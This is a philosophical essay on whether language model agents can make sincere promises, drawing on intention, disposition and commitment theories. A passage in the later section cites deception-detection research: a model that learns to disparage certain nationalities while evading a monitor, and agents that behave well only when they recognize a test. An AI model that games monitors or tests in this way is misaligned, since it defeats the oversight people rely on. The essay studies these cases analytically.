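Denying that chatbots speak has fewer drawbacks than Löhr suggests. We can describe what happened fairly well by saying that Alexa produced a sentence people use for promising, that you relied on it, and that Amazon sold a product that produces such sentences. The view that chatbots do speak needs more explanation. An agent could perhaps answer for a failure by explaining and correcting it, but it has no money to compensate you with, and Löhr doesn't say what else its responsibility would consist in.

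His example also makes the gap look wider than it usually is. Alexa's failure comes from machine learning that no one can explain, whereas a real agent may fail for a more ordinary reason, such as that nothing saved the promise or nothing was going to start the model on the release date. The deployer could have prevented that kind of empty commitment. The manual's wording also matters, because on Kissine's account a sufficiently blunt warning may mean that Alexa's words never amounted to a promise.

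But Löhr is right about the remaining cases, where the deployment could have kept the promise but didn't, for no reason anyone can find. Amazon can refund you and apologize for the product, but it cannot tell you why it broke its promise to you, because nobody at Amazon made that promise.

### Promises by email

Agents' promises also create a problem for human ones. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, considers someone who receives a promise by email and can no longer be confident that a person wrote it. We could count an email as a promise only if we know a person wrote it. This keeps the traditional link between speech acts and speakers' intentions, but it makes promising anything by email much harder. Or we could count agents' emails as promises too, but then we would have to give up the requirement that the speaker has an intention. Relying on the hearer's response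 instead wouldn't help much, because most theorists who do so think the hearer responds by recognizing what the speaker intended.

Cousens favors counting the emails as promises. On this proposal, an utterance is a promise because of how it changes the "conversational score," a running record of what the parties have said and committed to. If a message from a colleague's account reads "I'll send the figures by Friday," it adds a promise to the record, whoever or whatever typed it.

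In this example the account has a human owner, so it is fairly clear who should send the figures. When an agent writes from its own account, the record shows a promise, but we still need something like the proxy view to determine who has to keep it. The proposal may also mean that people can promise without intending to, as Cousens acknowledges. In Dickens's novel, a jury sided with Mr Pickwick's landlady, who claimed he had promised to marry her, and awarded her £750. If people can promise without intending to, Searle was too quick to say that Mr Pickwick made no such promise.

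## The view that sincerity is an intention at the moment of promising

If a language model agent can make promises, which skeptics deny, then on the usual view its promise is sincere if and only if it intends, when it makes the promise, to do what it promises. Later events, such as a server failure that stops the agent from keeping the promise or a lucky reminder that helps it do so, don't affect whether the promise was sincere.

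The view is old. Thomas Aquinas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a promise is the outcome of "a purpose of doing something," and that a purpose presupposes deliberation. The view is attractive because it distinguishes two ways of wronging someone. A borrower who intends to repay but gambles the money away a month later can cause the same loss as one who never intended to repay, but only the second deceived the lender on the day of the loan.

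### Neither a forecast nor a wish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes acting intentionally, acting with a further intention, and having an intention for the future. Sincerity depends on the third, which a person can have before acting on it. For example, someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book.

Intending to do something is different from predicting that you will do it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić gives the example of deciding in a café to have an espresso. Your knowledge that you will have one comes from your decision, not from noticing that you always have one. A developer who has read ten thousand of an agent's conversations might be able to predict that it will send a reminder it promised. The agent could make the same prediction about itself without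 intending to send the reminder.

An intention also differs from a wish. Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that he can want to play basketball and finish his paper today without being irrational, even if he knows he can't do both, but that it would be irrational to intend to do both.

Some philosophers, including Michael Thompson, deny that an intention for the future is a mental state. In their view, intending to do something means already being on the way to doing it. This view is appealing for agents because anyone with access can check for a preparatory step, such as a calendar entry. But some intentions need no preparation. The encyclopedia gives the example of a plan to blink at 3 pm tomorrow. Similarly, an agent that promises not to tell your sister about a surprise party has nothing to set up.

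### What intentions do

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That settles whether he is going, but he still has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he has to choose a cab or a bus. When the time comes, he will normally act on his plan without reconsidering it.

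Similarly, an agent that intended to send the reminder would look for a way to send it and might ask which time zone the user is in. If the user then told it to mute all notifications until noon, it would notice the conflict. An agent that says "I'll remind you at 9" and then mutes everything without comment probably did not intend to send the reminder.

Intentions also have to be stable. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows now. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out stability. Suppose someone who has decided to go to the theater learns on the way that there is also a string quartet concert. She might prefer the concert if she stopped to think, but that would take time and effort, and it can be reasonable to go to the theater anyway. For Bratman, a disposition not to reconsider unless some relevant belief or desire changes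 is part of what makes a state an intention. An agent that works out from scratch at every step what would be best has at most the kind of interim report Davidson described.

### A persistent goal

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), partly as a specification for artificial agents. Their central notion is a persistent goal. In shorter symbols than those of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent has a persistent goal that φ when

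C(Lφ) ∧ B(¬φ) ∧ [ B(φ) ∨ B(Nφ) comes before ¬C(Lφ) ].

C(p) means that p holds in every future the agent has settled on, and the agent must think all of these futures possible. B(p) means that the agent believes p. Lφ means that φ is false now but will come true, and Nφ means that φ will never come true. The part in square brackets applies only if the agent gives up the goal at some point.

An agent has a persistent goal that the user receive the 9 am reminder if it has settled on a future in which the user receives it, believes that this hasn't happened yet, and won't give up the goal until it believes either that the user has received the reminder or that they never will. To intend an act is to have a persistent goal of having done it oneself, immediately after believing that one was about to do it. If the user's phone sends the reminder instead, the user still receives it, but the agent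 has not carried out an intention to send it.

Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, found that under certain conditions the theory implies that an agent's goal will be achieved even if the agent does nothing. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever. Suppose an agent is never wrong when it believes that the reminder has arrived, and never comes to think the reminder impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only when it correctly believes that the reminder has arrived, so the reminder must arrive. Creel and colleagues block this by also assuming that an agent that doesn't give up a goal as impossible must at some point have a plan and believe that it is carrying it out.

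That doesn't help with deadlines, though. An agent could do nothing until 9:01, correctly conclude that a 9 am reminder is now impossible, and drop the goal without violating the definition or the added assumption. An intention to keep a promise has to include acting in time.

The definition is also too rigid for promises. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent "fanatically committed" if it gives up a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. They contrast this with a relativized commitment, which the agent may also drop when other specified conditions hold. A promisor needs a commitment that ends when the promisee releases it, but a fanatically committed agent will send the reminder even after the user writes that the dentist has cancelled.

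### Promises as resolutions

Alida Liberman thinks that an ordinary intention is too weak for a sincere promise. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (2020), she imagines telling a friend that she promises to come to his band's show and currently intends to, but might change her plans if she gets a better offer. That hardly sounds like a promise, although it is perfectly fine as an intention. On her view, a promise expresses a resolution, which is an intention that is especially resistant to temptation, laziness and better offers.

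1. A promise expresses a resolution to do something, on the condition that the promisee accepts.
2. Someone with such a resolution is committed to acting on it unless they have a good excuse.
3. Someone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that come with it, whether or not they are in that state.

It follows that insincere promisors are bound too. The sincere ones are those who really have the resolution.

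For the second step, Liberman describes someone who resolves to eat at a Thai restaurant to break his habit of having pizza every day, but then has pizza because it's easier. Undermining his own plan is only a failure of rationality, whereas a promise is something we owe to another person. She suggests that the condition makes the difference. If you tell an elderly neighbor that you have resolved to mow his lawn so long as he stays on board with the plan, you have left the plan up to him, and he can resent it if you change your mind. She claims that the bare promise creates only a weak obligation. Much of the force of everyday promises comes from other things, such as the harm that breaking them would do.

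She supports the third step partly by arguing that other speech acts work the same way. A student caught using his phone in class may apologize only to protect his grade, but the apology still commits him to putting the phone away. She also argues that because people can't read minds, it would be unfair to expect them to work out whether a promise is sincere before relying on it.

Liberman's theory requires less of an agent than Searle's in one respect. Searle required the speaker to intend to take on an obligation. Liberman thinks the speaker can merely recognize that promising will create one, so you could promise your brother to look after his baseball glove just to put his mind at ease, as long as you understand that you are making a promise.

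The third step is the doubtful one for agents, and Liberman says she can't fully defend it even for people. The student could have been sorry, but if nothing in a system could ever amount to a resolution, it's not clear that there are any commitments for its words to carry. Her point about reading minds applies to anyone who talks to an agent, but it shows only that users may reasonably take the agent's words at face value, not that the agent is the one who owes them something.

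### What a model would need

Bratman describes intentions by what they do and the standards they have to meet, so we don't have to decide whether a model is conscious before looking for something in it that plays the same role. On the accounts above, this functional counterpart of an intention would need four features.

- It represents the act as the agent's own. Expecting a notification to arrive isn't enough, because the user can expect that too.
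- It is present when the agent writes the promise. A plan that the agent first forms the next morning, when it comes across the old message, is too late.
- It causes later steps toward the act, such as creating a calendar entry, so that without it the agent would be less likely to take them.
- It resists being dropped without a good reason. A release is a good reason, and so is an emergency. A request for a dinner recipe isn't.

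Since a model computes nothing between triggers, the state will usually have to produce something that lasts, such as the calendar entry, to prompt the promised action later. This needn't count against the agent, because people rely on diaries to keep appointments in the same way.

The sentence "I intend to remind you" is not by itself such a state. Models learn from text in which people reply to requests this way, so a model may produce the sentence whether or not it has a calendar. The sentence can still partly function as such a state, because it stays in the context, where the model reads it at the next step, and it may lead the agent to open the calendar. One could test this by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the agent still creates the calendar entry. A private plan needs the same test, since it too is text. As Marušić remarks to Marshall, "I intend to go" usually expresses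 something less than a settled intention, since people who have made up their minds say "I'll go."

### Sixty times in a hundred

Because software picks a model's words partly at random, the same agent can keep a promise on one run and break it on another. Suppose an agent writes "I'll remind you at 9," and we continue the conversation from that point 100 times. Each time, the user next asks for a dinner recipe. In 60 runs, the agent creates a calendar entry for the reminder and then finds a recipe. In the other 40, it finds a recipe but never creates the entry.

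At the moment of promising, all hundred copies have the same weights and the same context, so the model's internal activity is also the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. If sincerity is an intention at that moment, then the promises were either all sincere or all insincere, even though the agent kept 60 of them and broke 40.

Cohen and Levesque's definition gives a different answer because its last clause is about what the agent does later. Taken literally, it implies that the agent had a persistent goal in the 60 copies that kept the promise and lacked one in the 40 that broke it, even though nothing distinguished them when it promised. To keep sincerity at the moment of promising, we have to treat resistance as a disposition the agent already has at that moment, and the hundred copies as a way of measuring it. A disposition that gives way to a recipe four times in ten is barely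 a resolution, so by Liberman's standard all hundred promises look insincere, including the ones the agent kept.

The number of copies that follow through doesn't by itself settle whether the promises were sincere. If the agent tried to create the entry every time and the calendar service failed in 40 copies, the agent was still disposed to do what it promised, and all hundred promises could be sincere. It also matters whether the randomness comes before or after the promise. An agent might promise in 60 copies, decline in 40, and always follow through when it has promised. Those 60 promises raise no special problem, since people who make promises could often have decided differently too.

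### Knowing that you might fail

Kissine argues that "I promise to possibly attend the meeting" is unacceptable because a promise expresses an intention whose success is certain relative to some set of beliefs. Can an agent that knows from its own record that it is unreliable leave that belief out of the set?

On some accounts, a person can intend to do something while doubting that they will succeed. Bratman imagines playing a difficult video game in which he intends to hit a target but doubts that he will. He then imagines playing two such games at once, knowing that they are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He can reasonably try for both, but it would be irrational to intend to hit both, so trying must sometimes involve less than intending. Similarly, an agent whose two users both want the dentist's last appointment can try to get it for each of them, but it can't sincerely promise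 it to both.

In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) defends some promises that people have reason to think they may not keep. Someone who promises to quit smoking, knowing how often people fail, seems insincere if they believe they may well fail, and irrational if they believe they will succeed. Marušić answers that when an act is up to us, we should decide whether to do it rather than predict whether we will. Our reasons for doing it can then make it rational to believe that we will.

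In the interview he illustrates this with a marathon. Suppose you have an 80% chance of getting a place through the lottery for runners and an 80% chance of running if you get one, so your overall chance of running is 64%. You can make your decision to run conditional on getting a place, but not on whether you will run. You should instead use the second 80% to judge how difficult the marathon will be and how hard to train. He dislikes promises to try for the same reason. Saying "I promise to try to be faithful to you" presents a choice as if it were an accident that might happen to the speaker.

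Brinkerhoff (2021) replies in *The Promising Puzzle* that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but that our evidence supports following through more often than Marušić supposes. This seems the better approach for agents. If the agent can prevent its 40 failures by creating the calendar entry before it replies, it should do so, which will improve the evidence. If bad luck in sampling would cause the failures whatever the agent did, they are more like losing the lottery, and it should tell the user about them. It doesn't need to believe anything against the evidence in either case. Developers can also run the same agent thousands of times, which gives them far better evidence about it than anyone has about their first marathon.

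Liberman makes a similar distinction in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (2019). A farmer promises his daughter the farm. If he is unsure because the government may seize the land for a highway, he can still be fully committed, and the promise is permissible as long as she knows about the risk. If he is unsure because his friends jeer at him for trusting a woman with it and he may give in, then either he isn't committed enough or he has an unrealistic view of himself. How much of this second kind of uncertainty is acceptable depends on how much the promise matters to the promisee. By that standard, an easily distracted agent might permissibly promise to remind someone about a television program but not about their insulin.

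Liberman recommends that people who doubt their own resolve bind themselves in advance. Carmen Trutanich, a candidate for city attorney of Los Angeles, pledged that if he ran for higher office during his term, he would buy a full-page newspaper ad reading "I AM A LIAR." He ran and never bought the ad. Liberman suggests that he could have paid the newspaper in advance. An agent can do something similar much more easily by scheduling a reminder before promising it.

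Adding conditions to a promise is a less reliable remedy. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) discuss Marušić's example of promising to wait for someone "unless you meet someone else," which is hardly a commitment. "I'll remind you unless something else comes up" has the same defect, but "I'll remind you if you leave notifications on" doesn't, because its condition isn't about the agent's own resolve.

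### Indifference

Some people make a promise without intending either to keep it or to break it. They say "Sure, I'll call you" because it's polite, and give the call no further thought. Language model agents may often do the same, since they can produce a suitable reply to a request without representing the later act.

An indifferent promise is insincere on the view that sincerity is an intention, because the intention is missing. It is also insincere under Marsili's definition. Yet an indifferent promisor obviously differs from a swindler, whose plan depends on the promise being false. Liberman describes a related case in which someone promises to come to a party and intends to, but would skip it if they heard of a cooler one. She calls this a lack of good faith and thinks it is disrespectful even if the person turns up.

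The absence of deceit does not make an indifferent promise sincere. Whether the promiser is indifferent or plans not to call, the person waiting has been misled about whether anyone intends to call. But someone investigating an agent that keeps breaking its word should find out which fault it has. A plan to break the promise suggests that the agent is pursuing something against the user's interests, whereas an indifferent agent may only need software that makes it schedule the act before it promises.

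### Looking from outside

An obvious objection is that nobody outside the agent can tell whether it intends to keep its promise. A sincere agent and an indifferent one may write the same sentence, so a standard based on intention seems useless to someone deciding whether to rely on the promise or set an alarm.

The usual reply is that we infer human sincerity too. We conclude that a friend intends to help with the move on Saturday, for example, when she asks what time to come and turns down another invitation. Bratman's account explains why this is good evidence, because intending to do something leads a person to work out how to do it and to rule out conflicting plans. We can look for the same signs in an agent, such as whether it checks that it has permission to use the calendar before it answers.

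The reply is correct but incomplete, because the inference is less secure for agents. With other people, we can rely on a shared psychology and often on having known them for a long time. A model has learned from human writing how sincere people sound, so its warm reassurance is very weak evidence of sincerity. Checking the calendar is better evidence because it is a step toward doing what the model promised.

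Researchers in a laboratory can test an agent's promise in ways they can't test a friend's offer to help with a move. They can rerun the agent from the moment of its promise, read its private plan, or alter its internal activity and see whether it still creates the entry. The user with the dentist's appointment can't do any of this and has to rely mostly on how such agents have behaved before.

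## The views that look to conduct or to public commitment instead

Two accounts of promising start from how an agent behaves and what it has told the user, both of which the user can observe without looking inside it. On the conduct view, to mean a promise is to be disposed to keep it across the situations it covers, and sincerity requires no further inner state. On the public commitment view, a promise changes what the speaker owes. Both parties can see this change, and it doesn't depend on what the speaker had in mind.

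### Meaning it as a way of behaving

The conduct view owes a lot to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He pointed out that we could predict a chess program's moves by tracing the electricity through the chips or by studying the program's design. Someone playing against it instead assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out which move a sensible player would make. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if we can reliably predict a wide range of a system's behavior this way, the system really has beliefs and desires, and no deeper fact about its insides could show otherwise.

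Dispositionalists hold the closely related view that believing a shop is shut means being disposed to act in ways that would make sense if it were shut. What makes sense depends on what the person wants, since a shopper who believes this will stay at home and a burglar may set out. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, many dispositionalists therefore define belief and desire together, and ask whether a being's dispositions, taken as a whole, are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The paper applies this test to language agents from a 2023 experiment. One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents took their goals into account when deciding whether to attend to something new.

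That discussion is about belief and desire, but it extends easily to intention. Bratman's account of what intentions do already reads like a list of dispositions to look for means, rule out conflicting plans, and not reconsider the decision without a reason. A dispositionalist only has to add that these dispositions constitute intending and aren't just evidence of it.

For a promise, we also need to know which situations it covers. "I'll remind you at 9" still applies if the user then asks for a recipe, or if the calendar returns an error on the first attempt, but not if the user says that the dentist has cancelled. On this view, an agent means the promise if it would get the reminder sent in nearly all the situations the promise covers. Whether it does so on the actual evening is only one piece of evidence that it meant the promise.

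This view has advantages for software. The conduct theorist doesn't have to identify an "intention" in the model's internal activity, or decide whether a private plan expresses what the agent really thinks. The plan matters only if it affects what the agent goes on to do, in which case the agent's dispositions will reflect it. The view also allows a promise to be sincere or insincere when it is made, because the agent has its dispositions before anyone tests them.

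### The promise has to make a difference

An agent can break a sincere promise or keep an insincere one, so a cruder version of the view, which would call a promise sincere if and only if the agent keeps it, is wrong.

A match between word and deed is too weak a test of sincerity. Suppose a dental clinic's software texts every patient at 9 am on the day of the appointment. The clinic also runs an agent on its website that has no information about the texts but tells patients "I'll remind you at 9." Ten thousand patients in a row will get the reminder they were promised, but the texts would have gone out even if the agent had said nothing or had refused.

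It is too strong because a server can crash after a sincere promise, and promisors sometimes rightly change their minds. For example, an agent might hold back the message at 9 because the user has just written that they are driving. Looking at dispositions instead of single outcomes handles these cases, since we can set aside the occasions when something outside the agent failed or the agent had a good reason to stop. It does not solve the clinic case, where the match is highly regular.

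In the repaired version, an agent means its promise if the promise makes it more ready to do the act across the situations the promise covers, and if it gives up the act only for a good reason. Researchers can measure the promise's effect by running the same agent with and without it.

Even this needs care, because people sincerely promise things they would have done anyway. Your neighbor takes the 8:15 bus to work every day, and she promises to be on it tomorrow to help you with a suitcase. She means it, although she would have been on the bus anyway. You can see what the promise adds only if her other reason for taking the bus disappears. If her office closes for the day and she still comes, or at least phones you, the promise affected what she did. So a fair test of the clinic's agent would include a day when the texting service is down and the agent knows it. An agent that meant what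 it said would then try to send the message itself.

### Is this more than reliability?

One worry is that many things behave reliably without meaning anything. Suppose an engineer wires a coffee machine so that playing a recording of "I'll have your coffee ready at seven" also starts the timer. The words make a difference, since there would be no coffee without the recording, and the machine works every morning, but nobody would call it sincere.

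A defender of the conduct view can reply that the machine's dispositions are far too narrow. Someone who meant the promise would stop if you shouted that you were leaving for the airport, and would look for more water if it ran out, but the machine would do neither.

Research on deception in AI systems relies on the same distinction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests a learned response rather than an attempt to change what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice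 believe anything.

We can treat promises in the same way. An agent might have learned to create a calendar entry whenever its own reply contains the words "remind you". To test this, we could tell it that the user has already set an alarm, or ask it to write a story in which one character promises to remind another. If it still creates entries, it is like the dog. If it changes the entry when the appointment moves, tries another way to remind the user when the calendar fails, and tells the user when nothing works, the simple explanation becomes hard to defend. At some point, saying that the agent did all this without meaning the promise adds nothing to our description of it.

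Smith and colleagues are less optimistic about reaching that point. In one of their examples, developers trained a model to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically. It might have planned this to get past the monitor, or it might have picked up a reflex for describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they think confirming this would require further investigation. They argue more generally that it is hard to establish what a current language model believes or wants, and that in the worst case its behavior may not settle the question.

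The conduct view also has doubtful implications for some human promises. Suppose a man promises his daughter that he will quit smoking. He throws away his cigarettes and avoids his usual bar, but he is disposed to give in within days. If sincerity is a disposition to do the promised act, he was insincere, yet most of us would say that he meant it and was weak. The conduct theorist can reasonably reply that the relevant dispositions include his disposition to take steps such as throwing away the cigarettes. But this brings the view much closer to the intention-based view it was supposed to replace, because sincerity then depends on a pattern of trying, and trying involves intention.

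The opposite case is harder for the conduct view. A borrower plans to skip town without repaying, but he is so soft-hearted that he would lose his nerve and pay when the day came. He is disposed to keep the promise, perhaps partly because he made it, yet he was lying when he made it. The conduct theorist can point to other dispositions, such as looking up bus times and hiding his new address. But even if he did none of that and the plan stayed in his head, we would call his promise insincere if we learned of the plan, and I think many people will reject the conduct view for this reason. The intuition is weaker for an agent. If its private plan reads "I'll say this to end the conversation" and it then arranges the reminder in every variation anyone tries, it's natural to treat the plan as a stray piece of text.

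In practice, nobody can try every variation, either. A disposition covers indefinitely many situations, including ones that testers haven't thought of, and an agent that can recognize a test may behave well only in tests. Smith and colleagues note the common argument that a capable enough schemer would be very hard to tell from an honest model by its behavior. The conduct view can distinguish sincerity from reliability in principle, but a user who has seen nothing but kept promises knows only that the agent has been reliable.

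### Why software researchers gave up on mental states

In the 1990s, computer scientists designed languages that let programs from different companies do business with one another. Each message had an explicit type, such as "inform", "request" or "promise", and the designers had to say what each type meant. The best-known languages, KQML and a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined these types by the beliefs and intentions of the programs that exchanged the messages.

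Suppose a seller's program informs a buyer's program that a camera is in stock. On a definition of this kind, whether the seller has used "inform" correctly depends on whether its program believes the camera is in stock, which the buyer can't check. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even someone who knew every detail of how a program works could not uniquely determine what it believes and intends. A standard that nobody can check is not much use between competitors. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* likewise contrasts mental attitudes, which outsiders generally can't determine, with commitments, which they can fully verify.

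Singh also objected on philosophical grounds that communication is public, and that an exchange of words has an effect even if the parties lack the "right" beliefs and intentions. Raising your hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not you meant to bid. Clicking "submit" in an online shop authorizes a charge to your card even if you weren't paying attention.

His proposal was to define messages by the social commitments they create. A social commitment is always made by one party to another, whereas in Cohen and Levesque's theory an agent is committed to its own goal and nobody else needs to know. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, turned the idea into software. Each commitment is a record that other agents can inspect and that doesn't depend on any agent's internal workings. Any agent can establish objectively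 whether someone has violated it.

### The life of a reminder

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The promisor x is committed to the promisee y to bring about p, and G is the group whose rules apply, such as an online marketplace. Computer scientists call x the debtor and y the creditor. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on this and on later work by Fornara and Colombetti, and use a version that suits language model agents better:

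c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

| Part | Meaning | In the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| x | Promisor | The agent, or whoever it speaks for |
| y | Promisee | The user |
| φ | Condition | It is 9 am on the day of the appointment |
| α | Act | Send the user a reminder |
| ρ | Release | The user calls it off |
| δ | Time window | From 9:00 to, say, 9:05 |

The user's request, "Can you remind me at 9?", doesn't commit the agent to anything, because nobody can commit somebody else just by asking. Fornara and Colombetti say that it creates a precommitment, which the agent can accept or reject. The agent accepts by answering "I'll remind you at 9", which commits it. The commitment is conditional until 9:00 the next morning, when the reminder becomes due. The agent discharges the commitment if it sends the reminder by 9:05. It violates the commitment if it doesn't, unless the user has released it, for example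 by writing during the evening that the dentist has cancelled.

At each step, anyone with a clock and the messages can tell what state the commitment is in without asking what the agent believed.

The form also handles quite different promises. Fornara and Colombetti distinguish a statement that has to become true at some point in a period from one that has to stay true throughout it. A promise to remind you of something is the first kind. A promise not to tell your sister about her surprise party is the second, so the agent violates it the moment it tells her and fulfills it only when the party starts. If the agent promises "I'll remind you to take an umbrella if it's raining" and the day is dry, the commitment lapses without being violated.

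It is also important to distinguish the promisee from the person who benefits. In Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a shipping company commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The customer gets the package, but the commitment is to the merchant, which matters if someone wants to cancel the delivery.

### The power of release

Normally only the promisee can release someone from a promise, for instance by saying "Don't worry, I'll take the train" to a friend who has promised a ride to the airport. Philosophers call this the power of release. This control over whether the obligation continues is a large part of what it means for a promise to be owed to someone.

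Agents that work for whole teams make the question of who holds this power a practical one. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, consider an assistant in a group chat that has told Alice it will book a meeting room once the agenda is final. Then a colleague writes, "Don't book it." It's tempting to treat this as two people giving conflicting instructions, and to obey the more senior one or the one who spoke last. But the assistant made its promise to Alice, and the colleague is trying to give away something of hers. Wei and colleagues define the people with standing to release a commitment c as

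St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c},

where y is the promisee and π is the policy of whoever operates the agent. Alice's manager is not in this set merely by outranking her. A junior colleague is in it if Alice has asked him to decide while she is away.

Their analysis distinguishes a release from several things that resemble it. "Alice told me she doesn't need the room" is only evidence that Alice may have released the assistant from its promise, and the assistant should ask her. "That room is closed on Friday" is a reason to think the promise can't be kept. Anyone may report that, but the assistant should check it before giving up. If Alice has cancelled and a colleague then says to go ahead after all, the colleague can't revive the promise, just as he couldn't have ended it.

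The third part of the formula is the least like ordinary promising. If I promise you a lift, no company policy can let your boss release me from that promise. Such a release makes more sense at work, where Alice asked for the room as an employee and the company had a stake in it from the start. It would be much less acceptable for the company behind a consumer app to write a policy that lets it release its agent from promises to customers.

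Researchers disagree about whether the promisor can also cancel a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti allow only the promisee to cancel. Singh lets promisors cancel whenever they like and lets the group decide the consequences. For example, a marketplace may impose no penalty on a merchant who cancels an order and refunds the money because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but may expel one who cancels because he can now get a higher price. Singh argues that nobody can stop an independent party from backing out, so a theory should describe what happens when one does.

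For promises, Fornara and Colombetti's rule seems closer to the truth. A friend who phones the night before to say she won't drive you has treated you better than one who doesn't turn up, but she hasn't released herself from her promise. She has told you that she is going to break it. If she has an excellent excuse, we'd forgive her.

The way a promise is formalized can affect when it binds the agent. In the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a promisor who cancels a commitment before its condition holds ends it without violating it, while one who cancels afterwards violates it. If the condition is "it is 9 am", an agent could cancel the reminder at 8:59 without violating anything. Anyone using this scheme for promises should put 9 am in the time window and leave the condition empty, so that the agent is bound from the moment it says "I'll remind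 you".

The conduct view also needs the power of release. Part of meaning a promise is being disposed to stop when the right person says so, so an agent is no more faithful for sending the reminder after the user has called it off. We can use the six parts of the commitment to decide which situations a test of the agent's dispositions should include.

### The same idea in the philosophy of language

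Many philosophers and linguists now explain speech acts in general by the commitments they create. Geurts (2019) argues in *Communication as commitment sharing* that human communication is primarily a matter of negotiating commitments, and only secondarily of conveying what is in our minds.

One reason for these views is that people often perform speech acts without expressing the matching state of mind. Van der Leer (2026), in *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation*, gives the example of a market trader in Marrakech who tells you that a souvenir costs 100 dirham. You both know about haggling, so he doesn't believe the souvenir costs that much or expect you to believe it, but he has still made an assertion, as an opening offer. This is hard to explain on the traditional definition, on which asserting something means expressing a belief and the intention that the hearer share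 it.

Promises fit the commitment account especially well. If I promise to be home by noon, I take on an obligation that limits what I may do next, and other people can plan around it. Van der Leer remarks that commitments must be consistent with each other in a way that private attitudes need not be. That seems right for the agent that promises the dentist's last appointment to two users, because it has taken on two obligations that it cannot both meet, whatever it intends.

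Ball argues in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* that such commitments are real and not a figure of speech. When someone takes back an assertion, they have still said it, but something ends. Ball argues that what ends is a commitment that began with the assertion. He is discussing assertion, but releasing someone from a promise supports the same conclusion about promises. If you promise to drive me to the airport and I release you, you still made the promise, but something it started has ended.

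Ball thinks that to commit to something is to take on an obligation to ensure it. If I promise to meet you for dinner, I have to act so that I do. To ensure something, in his sense, is to make it come true safely, so that it would still have come true if things had gone slightly differently. If an agent creates the calendar entry in only 60 of 100 copies of the same conversation, we might say that it didn't ensure the reminder even in those 60, since with slightly different luck there would have been none. A user who got the reminder on time can hardly complain that the agent broke its promise, but they do have a reason not to rely on the agent again.

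All these theories assume that we can tell when someone has made a commitment. That was easy in Singh's languages, where promises were labeled as promises. Today's agents mostly write to people and to each other in ordinary English. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) observes that moving to protocols built on language models has made the intent of a message uncertain again, and that developers have to add strict checks to compensate. "I'll look into that" might be a promise or a polite way to end the conversation. On the commitment view, which it is depends on the conventions between the parties and on what the user could reasonably take the words to mean, so an outside observer has to interpret the words before verifying anything.

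### Is there room for sincerity?

Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport and doesn't appear. He is trustworthy and would never deceive anyone, so he must have forgotten or had an emergency. Singh uses this example to argue that we should be able to say the friend violated his commitment before we know anything about his state of mind. This is surely right, because if the promise existed only while the friend had the right intention, forgetting it would cancel it.

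But here the commitment view also seems to stop being about sincerity. On this view, the friend owed a ride and didn't give one, and the same is true of a con man who promised a ride and never meant to come. If that record is all the view considers, it can account for compliance but not for sincerity.

In Singh's example, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger but plainly can't have the goal of getting all of them on board, so a commitment can exist without a matching goal. Singh denies that this is deception, since the airline may have good evidence that at least 20 people won't show up. It is less clear that the airline's promises are sincere. If each ticket promises a seat, the airline lacks the intention to keep every promise whatever happens, and good evidence about no-shows doesn't change that. If each ticket instead promises a seat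 or compensation, and passengers know that, the promises can be sincere. Similarly, an agent that books two users into the same slot because people often cancel would need to tell both of them that it is promising the slot or compensation.

The commitment view does have an answer to the charge that it leaves sincerity out. Singh borrowed it from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who says something to somebody makes three claims at once: that it is true, that they are sincere, and that they are in a position to say it. In *A Social Semantics*, Singh turns each claim into a commitment. When x promises y that p, then

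- C(x, y, RFp): x is committed to y that p will come about in the future that actually happens;
- C(x, y, xIFp): x is committed to y to intending that p come about;
- C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇒ RFp): x is committed to the group G that when x promises this, it will happen, or in other words that x can make it happen.

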